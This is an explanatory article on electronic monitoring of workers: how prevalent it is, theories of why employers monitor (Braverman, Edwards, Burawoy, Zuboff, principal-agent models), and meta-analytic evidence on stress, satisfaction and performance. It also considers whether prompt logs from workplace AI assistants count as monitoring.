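# Electronic performance monitoring and AI assistants that log workers' activity

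## What electronic performance monitoring is

Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse information related to how people do their jobs. Examples include call centres recording agents' conversations, haulage firms tracking their lorries by satellite and office software counting keystrokes. Research on the subject began in the 1980s, mostly with telephone work. In 1987 a report for the US Congress defined "electronic work monitoring" as the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". Researchers have used that wording ever since, according to Kalischko and Riedl (2021) in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, but newer definitions are broader. *EPM 20/20*, a review by Ravid, Tomczak, White and Behrend, includes any information that relates to job performance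 directly or indirectly, which covers much more than productive activity. In a call centre, for example, the technology can record an agent's trips to the bathroom as well as her calls, as Kalischko and Riedl point out.

A supervisor watching in person can observe only a few people at a time, and they can usually see her doing it. Software can watch everyone, all day or occasionally, openly or unseen, with or without warning. It can also record things a supervisor couldn't observe, such as the contents of an email or a worker's heart rate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, notes that a supervisor usually gathers information deliberately, whereas software can keep gathering it when nobody has thought much about what it is for.

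Electronic monitoring can also miss the reasons behind a worker's results. A researcher interviewed by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, for *Digital Surveillance* (2025) gave the example of a hotel housekeeper who cannot finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor on the corridor would hear the reason, but a system that tracks finished rooms records only that the room is unfinished, and she may be reprimanded. The pharmacist Lannie Duong described something similar in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). Her patients had chronic illnesses, and she often needed interpreters to talk to them. She said her employer timed her calls and appointments, then asked in performance reviews why she took so long.

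### The main forms, and how common they are

GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024) reports that when the White House asked for public comments on workplace surveillance in 2023, people most often mentioned cameras and microphones, computer monitoring software, location tracking and wearable devices. The tools vary by job. Employers monitor office workers with screenshots, keystroke counts and call recording, and drivers with speed and braking sensors. Warehouse workers carry scanners that also time them.

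The best recent count comes from *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025), which reports a phone survey of 70,316 working-age people in all 27 EU member states. Between October 2024 and January 2025, interviewers called random mobile numbers and asked people with jobs whether their employer used digital tools to monitor any of nine things. The right-hand column below follows the grouping in a companion brief, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025).

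| What the employer monitors | Share of EU workers reporting it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | Time |
| Entry, exit and movement, e.g. by swipe card | 36% | Time |
| Activity in front of cameras | 14% | Physical |
| Internet use | 14% | Activity |
| Calls or emails | 12% | Activity |
| Keystrokes, screen or document use | 11% | Activity |
| Location of a work vehicle | 9% | Physical |
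| Social media profiles or public posts | 7% | Activity |
| Location in the workplace, by sensor | 4% | Physical |

Clocking in is common, while each kind of digital activity monitoring covers about one worker in seven at most. Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physical monitoring was consistently associated with poorer working conditions, while activity monitoring had only modest negative associations or none.

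Other surveys give very different totals, largely because they count different things. In *A new world of work*, from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, 17% of workers report that a computer program monitors their performance to some or a large extent. In the United States, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) found that 68% of 1,273 workers reported at least one form of monitoring, but a camera alone was enough to count. Managers give higher figures. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, puts adoption of "algorithmic management" tools at 90% in the United States and 79% on average in the European countries surveyed. However, the OECD counts managers whose firms provide such tools,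 and a tool may affect only some of a firm's staff.

The most widely circulated figures are the weakest. Kalischko and Riedl cite an estimate by the market research firm Gartner that half of companies used monitoring software in 2018 and almost 80% would by 2020. In *Evidence-based recommendations for employee performance monitoring*, Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2018) already put the share of organisations at nearly 80% in 2018, with security cameras included. Hertel-Fernandez cites a later Gartner finding that use among large businesses had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%. That implies about 30% before the pandemic, well below Gartner's figure for 2018, perhaps because Gartner changed what it counted. Hertel-Fernandez complains that private research of this kind seldom discloses its methods, and that much of the remaining evidence comes from journalism, case studies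 and exploratory surveys.

The European figures are based on workers' own reports. Workers can miss hidden monitoring, which would make the figures too low, and they can suspect monitoring that does not exist. The figures are best read as measures of what workers know or believe about their employers' monitoring.

### Four ways in which monitoring differs

Studies have long disagreed about the effects of monitoring. Kalischko and Riedl counted nine studies in which monitoring improved performance, four in which it worsened performance and seven in which it made no difference. *EPM 20/20* treats such contradictions as a sign that monitoring has several dimensions, and classifies it by purpose, invasiveness, synchronicity and transparency. A call-centre agent who answers billing questions for an electricity company, and whose calls the company records, can illustrate all four.

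**Purpose** is the reason the employer gives for monitoring, which may differ from its actual reason. If the company scores the agent's calls, ranks her against her colleagues and sets her bonus accordingly, the purpose is appraisal, a category that also covers monitoring to prevent losses or raise profits. If a trainer plays a call back to show her where the customer got confused, and her pay does not depend on it, the purpose is development. If the company keeps recordings only in case a customer disputes what was agreed or threatens her, the purpose is administration and safety. Ravid and colleagues use "surveillance" only for monitoring with no stated reason, a much narrower sense than the everyday one. The same recording could serve any or all of these purposes.

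**Invasiveness** is how far monitoring reaches into a person's privacy and freedom to act. It depends partly on what the employer records. Ravid and colleagues treat task performance, such as the length of the agent's calls, as the least invasive target, followed by her body or location, as with a camera over her desk, and then her thoughts, feelings and physiology. Some call centres already come close to this last category with software that rates tone of voice. One researcher warned GAO that such software could penalise a worker for not sounding cheerful on a call where cheerfulness would be inappropriate.

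The level of detail also matters, since an average for a team of twelve reveals less about the agent than a score with her name on it. Restrictions matter as well. The company might let only the trainer listen, delete recordings after a month, or let the agent pause the recorder when her child's school calls.

**Synchronicity** concerns when data is collected and when feedback is given. Software could analyse every call as it happens and immediately message the agent to slow down. A manager could instead pull five recordings a month and discuss them with the agent in the spring. A system may also collect data continuously but give feedback once a year.

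**Transparency** is how much the agent knows about the monitoring, from nothing to everything. She may hear dozens of times a day that calls are recorded and still not know who listens or what they do with the recordings.

The scheme is hard to apply to existing studies. In a 2020 draft of their meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), Ravid and colleagues compared monitored people with unmonitored ones. They left transparency, restrictions on employers, and the control workers had out of that comparison because they saw no sound basis for deciding what counted as a high or low level of each. For transparency, they used studies that directly compared more open monitoring with less open monitoring. The features that a rule about consent or data could most easily change are therefore among the harder ones to study using the older research.

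### How to read the numbers

Many of the findings are correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things vary together; 0 means no linear relation. Suppose a study of equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers finds an r of 0.20 between monitoring and stress. The difference between the groups is modest, and they overlap a great deal. If stress follows a bell curve in each group, about 58 in every 100 monitored workers are more stressed than the midpoint for all workers, compared with about 42 in every 100 unmonitored workers.

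A sample may be unrepresentative by chance, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero. An interval from -0.05 to 0.25 includes zero, but it also includes a fair-sized effect, so it does not show that monitoring has no effect. A correlation alone does not establish a cause either. An experiment that randomly assigns some people to be monitored and others not to be is much better evidence of causation.

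### The record an AI assistant leaves

An AI assistant is a language-model tool, supplied or allowed by the employer, that produces text in reply to what workers type or say. By the winter of 2024–25, 30% of EU workers had used AI tools for work in the previous year, mostly chatbots. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues think that workers did much of this on their own initiative, often on their own devices, where an employer may have no record of it. If the company runs the assistant, it may hold prompt logs and usage data. A prompt log is a stored copy of what a worker typed or said, usually with the reply and the time. Usage data are counts and times of use, without the content. The nine monitoring questions in the European survey did not cover either kind of record.

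An employer installs a keystroke counter to learn what its workers are doing, but it installs an AI assistant to get work done. When a call-centre agent asks the assistant about an unfamiliar tariff, the system cannot answer without receiving her words, so the record is a by-product of help she asked for. Keeping the record afterwards and letting somebody read it are separate choices.

Whether a log of a worker's prompts to an AI assistant counts as monitoring depends on the definition. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues define monitoring as gathering and analysing data and then using them to influence the people they came from. They also note that general-purpose systems can collect data about workers without anyone intending it. A prompt log that nobody opens is not yet monitoring under this definition. That seems right, but it offers little reassurance, because a worker cannot tell whether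 anyone has opened the log, and a manager who later wants evidence against her can still read a year of her questions.

The typology does not settle the matter either. A question about a tariff is ordinary work, which would put it at the mild end of the invasiveness scale, but it is also a written statement of something the agent did not know, and that is closer to her thoughts than the length of a call is. She has an unusual kind of control, since she decides what to type and whether to type anything. But to exercise it she has to go without the assistant's help, whereas the recorder on her telephone never required her to give up help.

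It is therefore unclear whether findings about call recording and keystroke counts hold for assistants. They may hold if people are affected by knowing that a manager could look, but they may not if getting useful help changes how people feel about the record, or if being able to hold back a question changes what they do. Much of the case for requiring workers' consent and limiting what employers may keep depends on the answer. If the older findings apply, advocates of these rules can cite decades of research into stress, performance and trust. Otherwise they need new studies of assistants, or an argument that reading a worker's questions without her agreement wrongs her even when it does her no measurable harm.

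## Labour-process theory and other accounts of why employers monitor

Whether the older findings apply to AI assistants depends partly on why employers record work. Sociologists and economists give different answers, but both start from what the employment contract leaves open. A call-centre agent's contract fixes her hours and pay, but not how many customers she will help or how hard she will try with a difficult one.

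### Buying time and getting work

The main sociological explanation of why employers monitor workers is labour-process theory. The labour process is how an employer turns the working time it has bought into work done, and the modern theory begins with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by the Marxist Harry Braverman. He starts from the point that people cannot hand over their capacity for work and can only let an employer use it for an agreed period. The output depends on the worker's state of mind, the equipment and the supervision, among other things.

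An employer could avoid the problem by buying finished work. Early industrialists often tried this, paying families by the piece to make cloth or nails at home, or contracting with gangs of miners. They got irregular output, uneven quality and a good deal of theft. Above all, as Braverman stresses, they could not change how people did the work. Employers gained that ability by bringing workers under one roof for fixed hours, but they then had to control what workers did during those hours.

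Controlling the pace of work is difficult when workers know the job better than their manager does, because they can then decide how long it takes. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", told a committee of Congress that a workman who found a quicker method had every reason to keep it to himself. He said a gang loading pig iron was unlikely to adopt a system that kept one man in eight and dismissed the rest.

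Taylor wanted managers to collect the workmen's knowledge and reduce it to rules, and to move all planning from the shop floor to an office. The office would give each man written instructions, usually a day ahead, stating the method and the time allowed. In 1880, at the Midvale Steel Company, he began experiments on metal cutting that lasted twenty-six years. He ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests on twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool, and condensed the results into a slide rule. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on it rather than their own judgement.

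Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution, in which some people plan the work and others carry it out. The office has to plan, time, check and file whatever happens on the shop floor, which produces a large body of records that he calls a "paper replica of production". On this account, monitoring serves mainly to move knowledge of the job to management, and catching idlers is a minor purpose. Management also gains bargaining power, because an employer that owns the method can hire cheaper people to follow it. Taylor acknowledged this when he wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

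He also defended the system by arguing that it let a labourer do much of a machinist's work for better wages, while the machinist could rise to foreman. Braverman replies that growing industries do offer some people such openings, but that these openings hide a long decline in the skill ordinary jobs require. The same dispute could arise over an AI assistant that lets a new recruit handle calls that used to need years of experience.

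Prompt logs fit this theory quite well. For example, when an agent tells the assistant how to calm a customer who was billed incorrectly, then corrects the draft until it sounds right, she writes down part of her craft. Taylor needed decades of tests to collect such knowledge, but the software collects it while she works, and her employer could use it to write scripts or train an AI system. However, many prompts show what a worker does not know, and management can learn little about her methods from those.

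Critics have long complained that Braverman exaggerated the loss of skill and neglected workers' outlook and struggles. *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024), an appraisal for the book's fiftieth anniversary, credits it with founding the field but argues that researchers must develop its analysis further because capital and labour have changed so much. For the study of monitoring, the neglect of workers matters most, because Braverman explains why managers would want a record but says much less about what workers do when they know they are being recorded.

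### Forms of control

Richard Edwards gave conflict a larger role in *Contested Terrain* (1979), a history of control in American firms. He argued that employers changed their methods as workers' resistance made the old ones costly. He described three forms of control. In simple control, an owner or foreman gives orders and punishes workers in person. In technical control, the employer uses machinery to set the task and pace, as on an assembly line. In bureaucratic control, the employer relies on written rules, job grades, appraisals and a promotion ladder.

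An AI assistant could serve simple, technical or bureaucratic control. A supervisor who searches a worker's log for a reason to dismiss her is using simple control with better evidence. If the assistant drafts every reply and tells the worker what to do next, the control is technical. If the company includes her use of the assistant in her annual appraisal, the control is bureaucratic.

*Algorithms at Work* (2020), by Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, updates Edwards's scheme by reviewing research on workplace algorithms. It groups employers' uses of algorithms under his three tasks of control. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can see or do and by recommending actions. They evaluate workers by recording and rating them, and discipline them by replacing some and rewarding others. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithmic control can be more comprehensive,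 immediate and interactive than older forms, and more opaque. An agent will find it harder to dispute a low score than a foreman's opinion that she is slow if she cannot see how the software calculated the score.

Storing workers' prompts only creates a record of their activity. Employers gain much more power from that record when they connect it to ratings, pay or dismissal.

### Why workers cooperate

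People often work harder than anyone forces them to, so control cannot be the whole explanation. Michael Burawoy tried to explain why in *Manufacturing Consent* (1982, first published in 1979). He spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory where operators received a guaranteed wage and could earn more by beating a quota. Bonuses could raise their pay to 140% of the base rate, according to *Putting Labor Process in Play* (2025), an essay in the magazine Cosmonaut.

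The operators called this "making out" and played it as a game, for pride as well as money. They held back some finished pieces, a "kitty", to hand in on a bad day, because turning in too many at once might have led management to raise the quota. Burawoy argued that by playing the game they came to accept its rules, so the company got its output without close supervision.

"Consent" here means willing participation, not legal permission to collect data. Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent revisited* (2012) describes factory discipline as a mixture of coercion and consent. In an interview published by Social Science Space, *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he linked consent to advanced capitalism, particularly where unions were strong and workers had rights as well as obligations.

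Operators could keep a kitty of finished pieces because management counted only the pieces they handed in. A complete record of output would have ended that part of the game. But a new count can also start a new game. If the electricity company published a league table of assistant use, some agents would probably try to top it, whether or not they had anything to ask the assistant.

### Machines that record the work

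The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff explained where such counts come from in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), after years of research in paper mills, offices and other workplaces. Older machines that took over a task left little trace of how it went, but a computer can also produce information about the task. Zuboff coined the verb "informate" for producing this information, and her website describes the growing mass of records as an "electronic text".

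In *Measuring Everything That Moves*, the sociologist Gary Marx contrasts newer tools with earlier monitoring, in which managers relied on their senses, their memory and records that workers often made by hand. With a prompt log, workers again write the record, though they don't write it as a report.

Zuboff thought that the information computers record about work could improve it, because everyone could learn from it, but she also saw why managers might prevent this. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, reconstructs her argument as a loop. Computers let workers learn about the whole process, and some learn more than their managers. The managers feel threatened and use the information to enforce discipline. Workers then use the technology to defend themselves, which further weakens the managers' authority, and managers who depend on the screen lose touch with the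 work. On this account, monitoring protects managers' standing as much as the firm's profits, though Zuboff insisted that managers could choose otherwise.

Her other idea is anticipatory conformity. People who expect to be observed adjust their behaviour in advance so that nobody needs to correct them. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) cites a study in which London bus drivers changed what they did so that the monitoring system would not flag them. An agent with an AI assistant could likewise avoid asking it a basic question about tariffs because she can imagine her supervisor reading it, and the log would not show that she had held back.

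Zuboff's theory is well known but little tested. Burton-Jones and his assistants searched nine leading information systems journals, up to 2011, for references to Zuboff's book. They found 186 articles that mentioned it, 153 of them only in passing, and he thought it remarkable that nobody had tested so famous a theory. Anticipatory conformity was therefore still more a good hypothesis from fieldwork than a measured effect.

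### The electronic panopticon and its critics

Zuboff also compared the monitored office to the Panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. An inspector in a central tower could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not tell when he was looking, so they had to behave as if he always was. According to a review of her book in the Los Angeles Times (1988), Zuboff concluded that managers would probably use computers to scrutinise workers in the short term, but that workplace computers would probably also help make society more democratic.

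In *Someone to Watch over Me* (1992), Graham Sewell and Barry Wilkinson examined just-in-time manufacturing and total quality control. These methods seem to give factory teams more responsibility, but they argued that the methods also depend on detailed information about each worker's performance. Managers and team-mates can use this information to trace a fault to the person who caused it. Sewell and Wilkinson called this an "electronic panopticon", in which workers begin to discipline themselves because they know the system will expose their mistakes.

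Other writers soon applied the panopticon image to call centres. Peter Bain and Phil Taylor objected in *Entrapped by the "Electronic Panopticon"?* (2000) that surveillance there was far from perfect. In the British call centre they studied, supervisors had limited time to listen to calls, and agents found ways round the monitoring and resisted together, including through a trade union. The prison comparison leaves out much of this, since Bentham's prisoners sat in separate cells and could not organise.

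Later evidence supports their claim that workers resist. Sum and colleagues mention earlier studies in which call-centre workers left the line open after a call had ended, or pretended to be talking. They also analysed 200 posts from work forums on Reddit and interviewed 10 workers and managers. People commiserated with one another, hid what they were doing, worked slowly on purpose or quit. But 70 of the 200 posts came from r/antiwork, so the study cannot show how common such behaviour is. Sum and colleagues also stress the limits of resistance, since workers mostly acted alone and those who resist risk punishment if their employer finds out.

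If the panopticon reading is right, the possibility that a manager will read a prompt log should be enough to change what people type. But the workers Bain and Taylor studied learned from experience how closely their managers watched. Similarly, an agent who hears nothing about her log for six months may stop thinking about it.

### The economists' account

Economists call the employer a principal and the worker its agent. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) sets out the usual argument for monitoring. No contract can specify every detail of a job, so the worker has some discretion, and she knows more than her employer about how she uses it. If she cares only about her own interests, she will do as little as she can without endangering her pay. Monitoring reduces this difference in knowledge and lets the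 employer respond to what she does.

A simple version fits on one line. Let *c* be the cost to the worker of making an effort, *p* the chance that the employer notices if she does not, and *L* her loss if it notices. She makes the effort when

*p* × *L* ≥ *c*

Suppose a worker values avoiding an afternoon's effort at £40 and would lose £400 if caught loafing. If the chance of being caught is 5%, her expected loss from loafing is £20, which is less than £40, so she loafs. If monitoring raises the chance to 15%, her expected loss is £60, so she works.

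Diligent workers can gain from this. Suppose one worker in ten loafs, and loafers finish 60% of their jobs late while diligent workers finish 20% late through bad luck. Of every 100 jobs, diligent workers then finish 18 late and loafers finish 6 late. A manager who blames loafing for every late job will be wrong three times out of four. A prompt log could clear an agent by showing that she spent twenty minutes checking an obscure rule for a customer, whereas a call timer would record only the length of the call.

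Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* also cites studies in which making work more visible motivated people, spread knowledge and helped them learn. Employers have reasons to monitor that have little to do with effort, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding legal liability. A company might reasonably want to know whether its staff are pasting customers' bank details into an AI assistant.

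The same inequality also implies that monitoring can hurt a diligent worker. An employer that cannot watch closely can still discourage loafing by paying above the going rate, so that workers have more to lose. If *c* is £40, the loss has to be £400 when the chance of discovery is 10%, but only £200 when it is 20%. Better monitoring therefore lets the employer cut the extra pay for everyone, including those who work hard. This is close to what Braverman feared, though he would have blamed the loss of workers' knowledge more than the rising risk of discovery.

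The economist Bruno Frey raised a different objection in 1993, summarised by Siegel and colleagues. He thought the standard argument too simple because monitoring also shows workers that their employer distrusts them, and they may respond by making less effort. In the example, monitoring would then raise *c* as well as *p*. If resentment raises the cost of an afternoon's effort from £40 to £80, an expected loss of £60 no longer deters loafing. Frey expected the damage to be worst where employer and worker had a personal relationship. Siegel and colleagues add that workers who see monitoring as a breach of the relationship may mistreat the organisation in return.

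An AI assistant has to receive workers' prompts, so the sign of distrust would probably be a manager's decision to keep the prompts for a year and read them every Friday.

### What the accounts predict about prompt logs

None of the older books discusses AI assistants, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Account | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
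| Braverman | Employers study logs for workers' methods, then standardise the job or hire less skilled people | Employers use logs only for security, and experienced workers keep their pay and discretion |
| Edwards; Kellogg and colleagues | Employers connect logs to ratings, pay and dismissal, and workers fight over the terms | Logs stay separate from appraisal for years |
| Burawoy | Workers compete over visible usage figures and come to accept the rules | Workers ignore the figures or resent them from the start |
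| Zuboff | Workers drop questions that might look bad before any manager objects, but ask more freely where everyone can learn from the records | Workers ask the same questions whether or not managers can read them |
| Sewell and Wilkinson | The possibility of a reader changes behaviour for good | Behaviour returns to normal when nobody seems to read the logs |
| Bain and Taylor | Workers test the system, then use their own phones, pad their prompts or organise | Workers comply even where evasion is easy and safe |
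| Principal-agent theory | Logs raise effort most where managers cannot easily judge results, and diligent workers may welcome them | Effort does not rise even there, and diligent workers object as much as anyone |
| Frey | Willing workers make less effort once managers say they will read the logs | Willing workers try just as hard as before |

Several of these accounts could be true at once, perhaps of different people in the same office, but they have different implications for a rule requiring consent. If Frey is right, asking workers first might prevent much of the damage, because a real request shows some trust. If Braverman is right, one worker's refusal achieves little, since the employer can learn the same methods from a colleague. Limits on how the employer may use the logs would then matter more than individual consent.

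Zuboff's account and Bain and Taylor's are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose a worker's log contains almost no basic questions. She may have kept them to herself, as Zuboff would expect, or asked them on her own phone, as Bain and Taylor might expect. She may also already know the job. A manager cannot tell which from the log. To find out, a researcher would have to tell some workers, chosen at random, that managers could read their prompts, assure the others that managers could not, and then find out what both groups asked elsewhere.

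## What monitoring does to performance, stress and job satisfaction

Researchers have compared monitored and unmonitored people in offices, call centres and many university laboratories. On average, monitored people are slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied with their jobs, and they perform no better. However, a few studies in companies found clear improvements when the employer checked for one specific thing, such as theft or wasted fuel. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what a particular employer can expect, and the reasons these studies differ from the average are important for prompt logs.

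### The averages

The most detailed figures come from a 2022 meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues. They screened 9,617 search results and kept 63 studies, which covered 70 separate samples and reported 233 effects. Some studies measured the same outcome in several ways, so the statistical model grouped effects by sample to keep those studies from counting too heavily. Siegel and colleagues registered in advance their predictions that monitoring would raise stress, lower job satisfaction and improve performance.

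| Outcome | Samples | Average r | 95% confidence interval | Range containing about 80% of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | -0.10 | -0.16 to -0.04 | -0.28 to 0.08 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | -0.12 to 0.34 |
| Performance | 32 | -0.01 | -0.06 to 0.03 | -0.14 to 0.12 |
| Counterproductive work behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | -0.12 to 0.30 |

They were right about stress and satisfaction but wrong about performance, where the confidence interval includes at most a tiny average gain. Monitored people also did slightly more counterproductive work behaviour, meaning deliberate acts against the employer's rules or interests, such as theft, loafing or sabotage. This fits Frey's point about distrust.

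These effects are small. With an r of 0.11, about 54 in every 100 monitored workers would be above the midpoint for stress, compared with 46 in every 100 unmonitored workers.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled a larger set, with 94 samples and 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find more stress, regardless of the characteristics of the monitoring. The two teams drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent results would be.

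In the 2020 draft of the same paper, Ravid and colleagues reported a result more favorable to employers, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and task performance (how well people do the core tasks of their jobs), with an interval from 0.03 to 0.19. The published version has 21 more samples and nearly 6,000 more people, which is the most likely reason the result changed.

The gain in the draft depended on how performance was measured and on the kind of monitoring. When Ravid and colleagues used a broader measure of performance, which also covered learning and contributions beyond the core job, the correlation fell to 0.05 and its interval included zero. For core tasks, the correlation was 0.20 for administrative and safety monitoring, 0.08 for appraisal and similar purposes, and -0.05 where the employer gave no reason for monitoring. The gain appeared when employers monitored people's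 bodies, locations or private behaviour, for instance with cameras, but not when they monitored the task itself, for instance by measuring typing speed.

The case that monitoring generally improves performance has weakened as researchers have gathered more studies. Earlier meta-analyses were more favourable. Carroll (2006) found that monitoring used to give feedback was associated with better performance, and Siegel and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Backhaus that also found a gain.

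The draft's average for stress was 0.19, higher than the figure from Siegel and colleagues. Ravid and colleagues wrote that stress rose for every purpose they could examine, but the interval for administrative and safety monitoring ran from -0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero. No study in the draft had measured stress when the stated purpose was to help workers develop, so an employer that uses recordings only for training can't tell from the draft whether its staff will be more stressed.

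### What an average hides

The confidence interval for stress in the table, 0.05 to 0.17, describes how precisely Siegel and colleagues estimated the average. It does not describe how much the effect varies from one study to another. For that they give the standard deviation of the true effects, which is an estimate of how far the studies would still differ if all of them were large enough to remove chance error. For stress it is 0.18. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average:

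0.11 - (1.28 × 0.18) ≈ -0.12

0.11 + (1.28 × 0.18) ≈ 0.34

At the upper end, about 64 in every 100 monitored workers would be more stressed than the midpoint, compared with 36 in every 100 unmonitored workers. At the lower end, the figures would be 45 for monitored workers and 55 for unmonitored workers. On the same assumption, roughly a quarter of the true effects are below zero, meaning that monitoring goes with less stress. The average of 0.11 therefore combines workplaces where monitoring goes with a lot of extra stress and others where it goes with none.

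Some of this variation may come from differences in what was measured. Researchers counted burnout, exhaustion, cynicism and pulse rate as stress, and monitoring may not affect them all equally. Even so, the range for performance, from -0.14 to 0.12, fits modest gains in some places and modest losses in others better than it fits no effect at all.

### Targets, feedback and the laboratory

Siegel and colleagues looked for features that could explain the variation. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was -0.25 when people had a performance target and -0.08 when they did not. This is plausible, since someone with a daily quota can fall short every day. But the -0.25 figure comes from two samples totaling 120 people, and targets made no clear difference to the results for stress or performance.

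The results for feedback are more surprising, because managers usually think feedback helps. When the monitoring system gave feedback, monitoring had a correlation of -0.31 with satisfaction and 0.27 with stress. Without feedback, the correlations were -0.10 and -0.02. Siegel and colleagues suggest that such feedback may be useless to workers, who learn how many items they have finished but not how to do the next one better.

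The apparent effect of feedback could simply be the effect of studying people in real jobs rather than in laboratories. All 11 samples that measured stress without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. For satisfaction, all five samples without feedback came from laboratories and both samples with feedback came from workplaces. Across all the studies, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratories and 0.16 in workplaces.

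Laboratory experiments probably don't capture the stress of being monitored at work. Siegel and colleagues describe one experiment in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and another in which they made as many paper aeroplanes as they could. No one's promotion depended on the results. Of the 32 samples used for the performance figure, 24 came from laboratories. In the eight workplace samples, the correlation between monitoring and performance was 0.04, with an interval from -0.03 to 0.11, so a small gain in real jobs remains possible.

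Workplace studies examine real jobs, but their comparisons are often poor. Employers can most easily monitor simple, repetitive work, which may be tedious and stressful with or without software. A researcher who compares monitored data-entry clerks with unmonitored planners may therefore attribute the effects of the job to the software. Only three of the workplace studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled were experiments. In the others, researchers compared existing groups or asked people how much their employers monitored them. If the same people also report their own stress, some of the correlation could arise because stressed workers notice monitoring more.

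These studies also covered a narrow range of people and settings. Participants' average age was under 29, most of the studies took place in the United States, and half dated from 2009 or earlier. Many of the participants who weren't students were clerical workers or call-centre staff. The findings are therefore more relevant to a call-centre agent than to a lawyer or an engineer, though lawyers and engineers may now use an AI assistant all day.

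### Telling workers, and giving them some control

Some studies compare kinds of monitoring, which is more useful to anyone writing rules for it. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, people who knew more about the monitoring were more satisfied. The correlation of 0.38 is large for this subject, but it comes from only four samples, and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. People with more control over the monitoring had better attitudes to work overall (0.24), although three small samples showed no clear effect on satisfaction.

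More invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (-0.22). This estimate could easily change, because it comes from only six samples and the interval only just excludes zero. Still, it gives employers no reason to expect that collecting more data will improve performance.

Ravid and colleagues' draft included only two studies that compared stress under more and less open monitoring, which they considered too few to pool. Openness may well reduce stress, but those two studies could not establish that. If the stress comes from the possibility of a bad appraisal, a clear explanation of how managers will use the data could even make it worse.

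A newer study helps separate the effect of collecting data from the effect of who can see it. Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and colleagues asked 886 people to react to descriptions of monitoring systems. When managers could see the data, people felt that the system invaded their privacy more, worried more about evaluation and accepted the system less, according to *Article published* (2025), a notice from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). These were reactions to imagined workplaces, and people may cope better or worse in real ones. But the finding is directly relevant to AI assistants, because a company can store prompts for security without letting line managers see them.

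### Companies where monitoring worked

The best evidence in favour of monitoring comes from research on a few companies that wanted to change a particular behaviour. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that adopted Restaurant Guard, software that searched sales records for patterns suggesting theft by staff. A waiter might, for example, take cash for a meal and then cancel the order on the till.

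The restaurants adopted it at different times, which allowed Pierce, Snow and McAfee to use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that weekly takings rise from $40,000 to $43,500 in restaurants that have just installed the software. Over the same weeks, takings rise from $40,000 to $41,000 in restaurants that are still waiting for it. The estimated effect is

($43,500 - $40,000) - ($41,000 - $40,000) = $2,500 a week

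Restaurants still waiting for the software show how a busy season would have affected results without it. This comparison fails if firms install the software first where business is already picking up. In their 2013 working paper, Pierce and colleagues argued that the timing of installation at individual restaurants was plausibly unrelated to such changes in business.

After restaurants installed monitoring software, theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because staff changed their behavior rather than because the restaurants replaced them. Revenue increased by about 7%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*. Waiters also earned more in tips, so the gain was not simply a transfer from staff to owners. A waiter who can no longer pocket the price of a meal has more reason to sell another bottle of wine. The data covered theft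 and sales, so they don't show whether the waiters found their shifts more stressful.

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment with telephone fundraisers who had a financial incentive to report false pledges. The company called some of the supposed donors back to check, and the researchers varied the rate of these checks while the fundraisers kept their usual managers. A significant fraction of the fundraisers cheated more when monitoring fell, much as economists' models of cheating predict.

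But a substantial proportion did not respond. Those who took advantage tended to see the company's general treatment of them as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues business experiments. Fair treatment may have kept people honest, or people inclined to cheat may have found it convenient to think badly of their employer. Either way, checking the people who didn't respond did little for the company.

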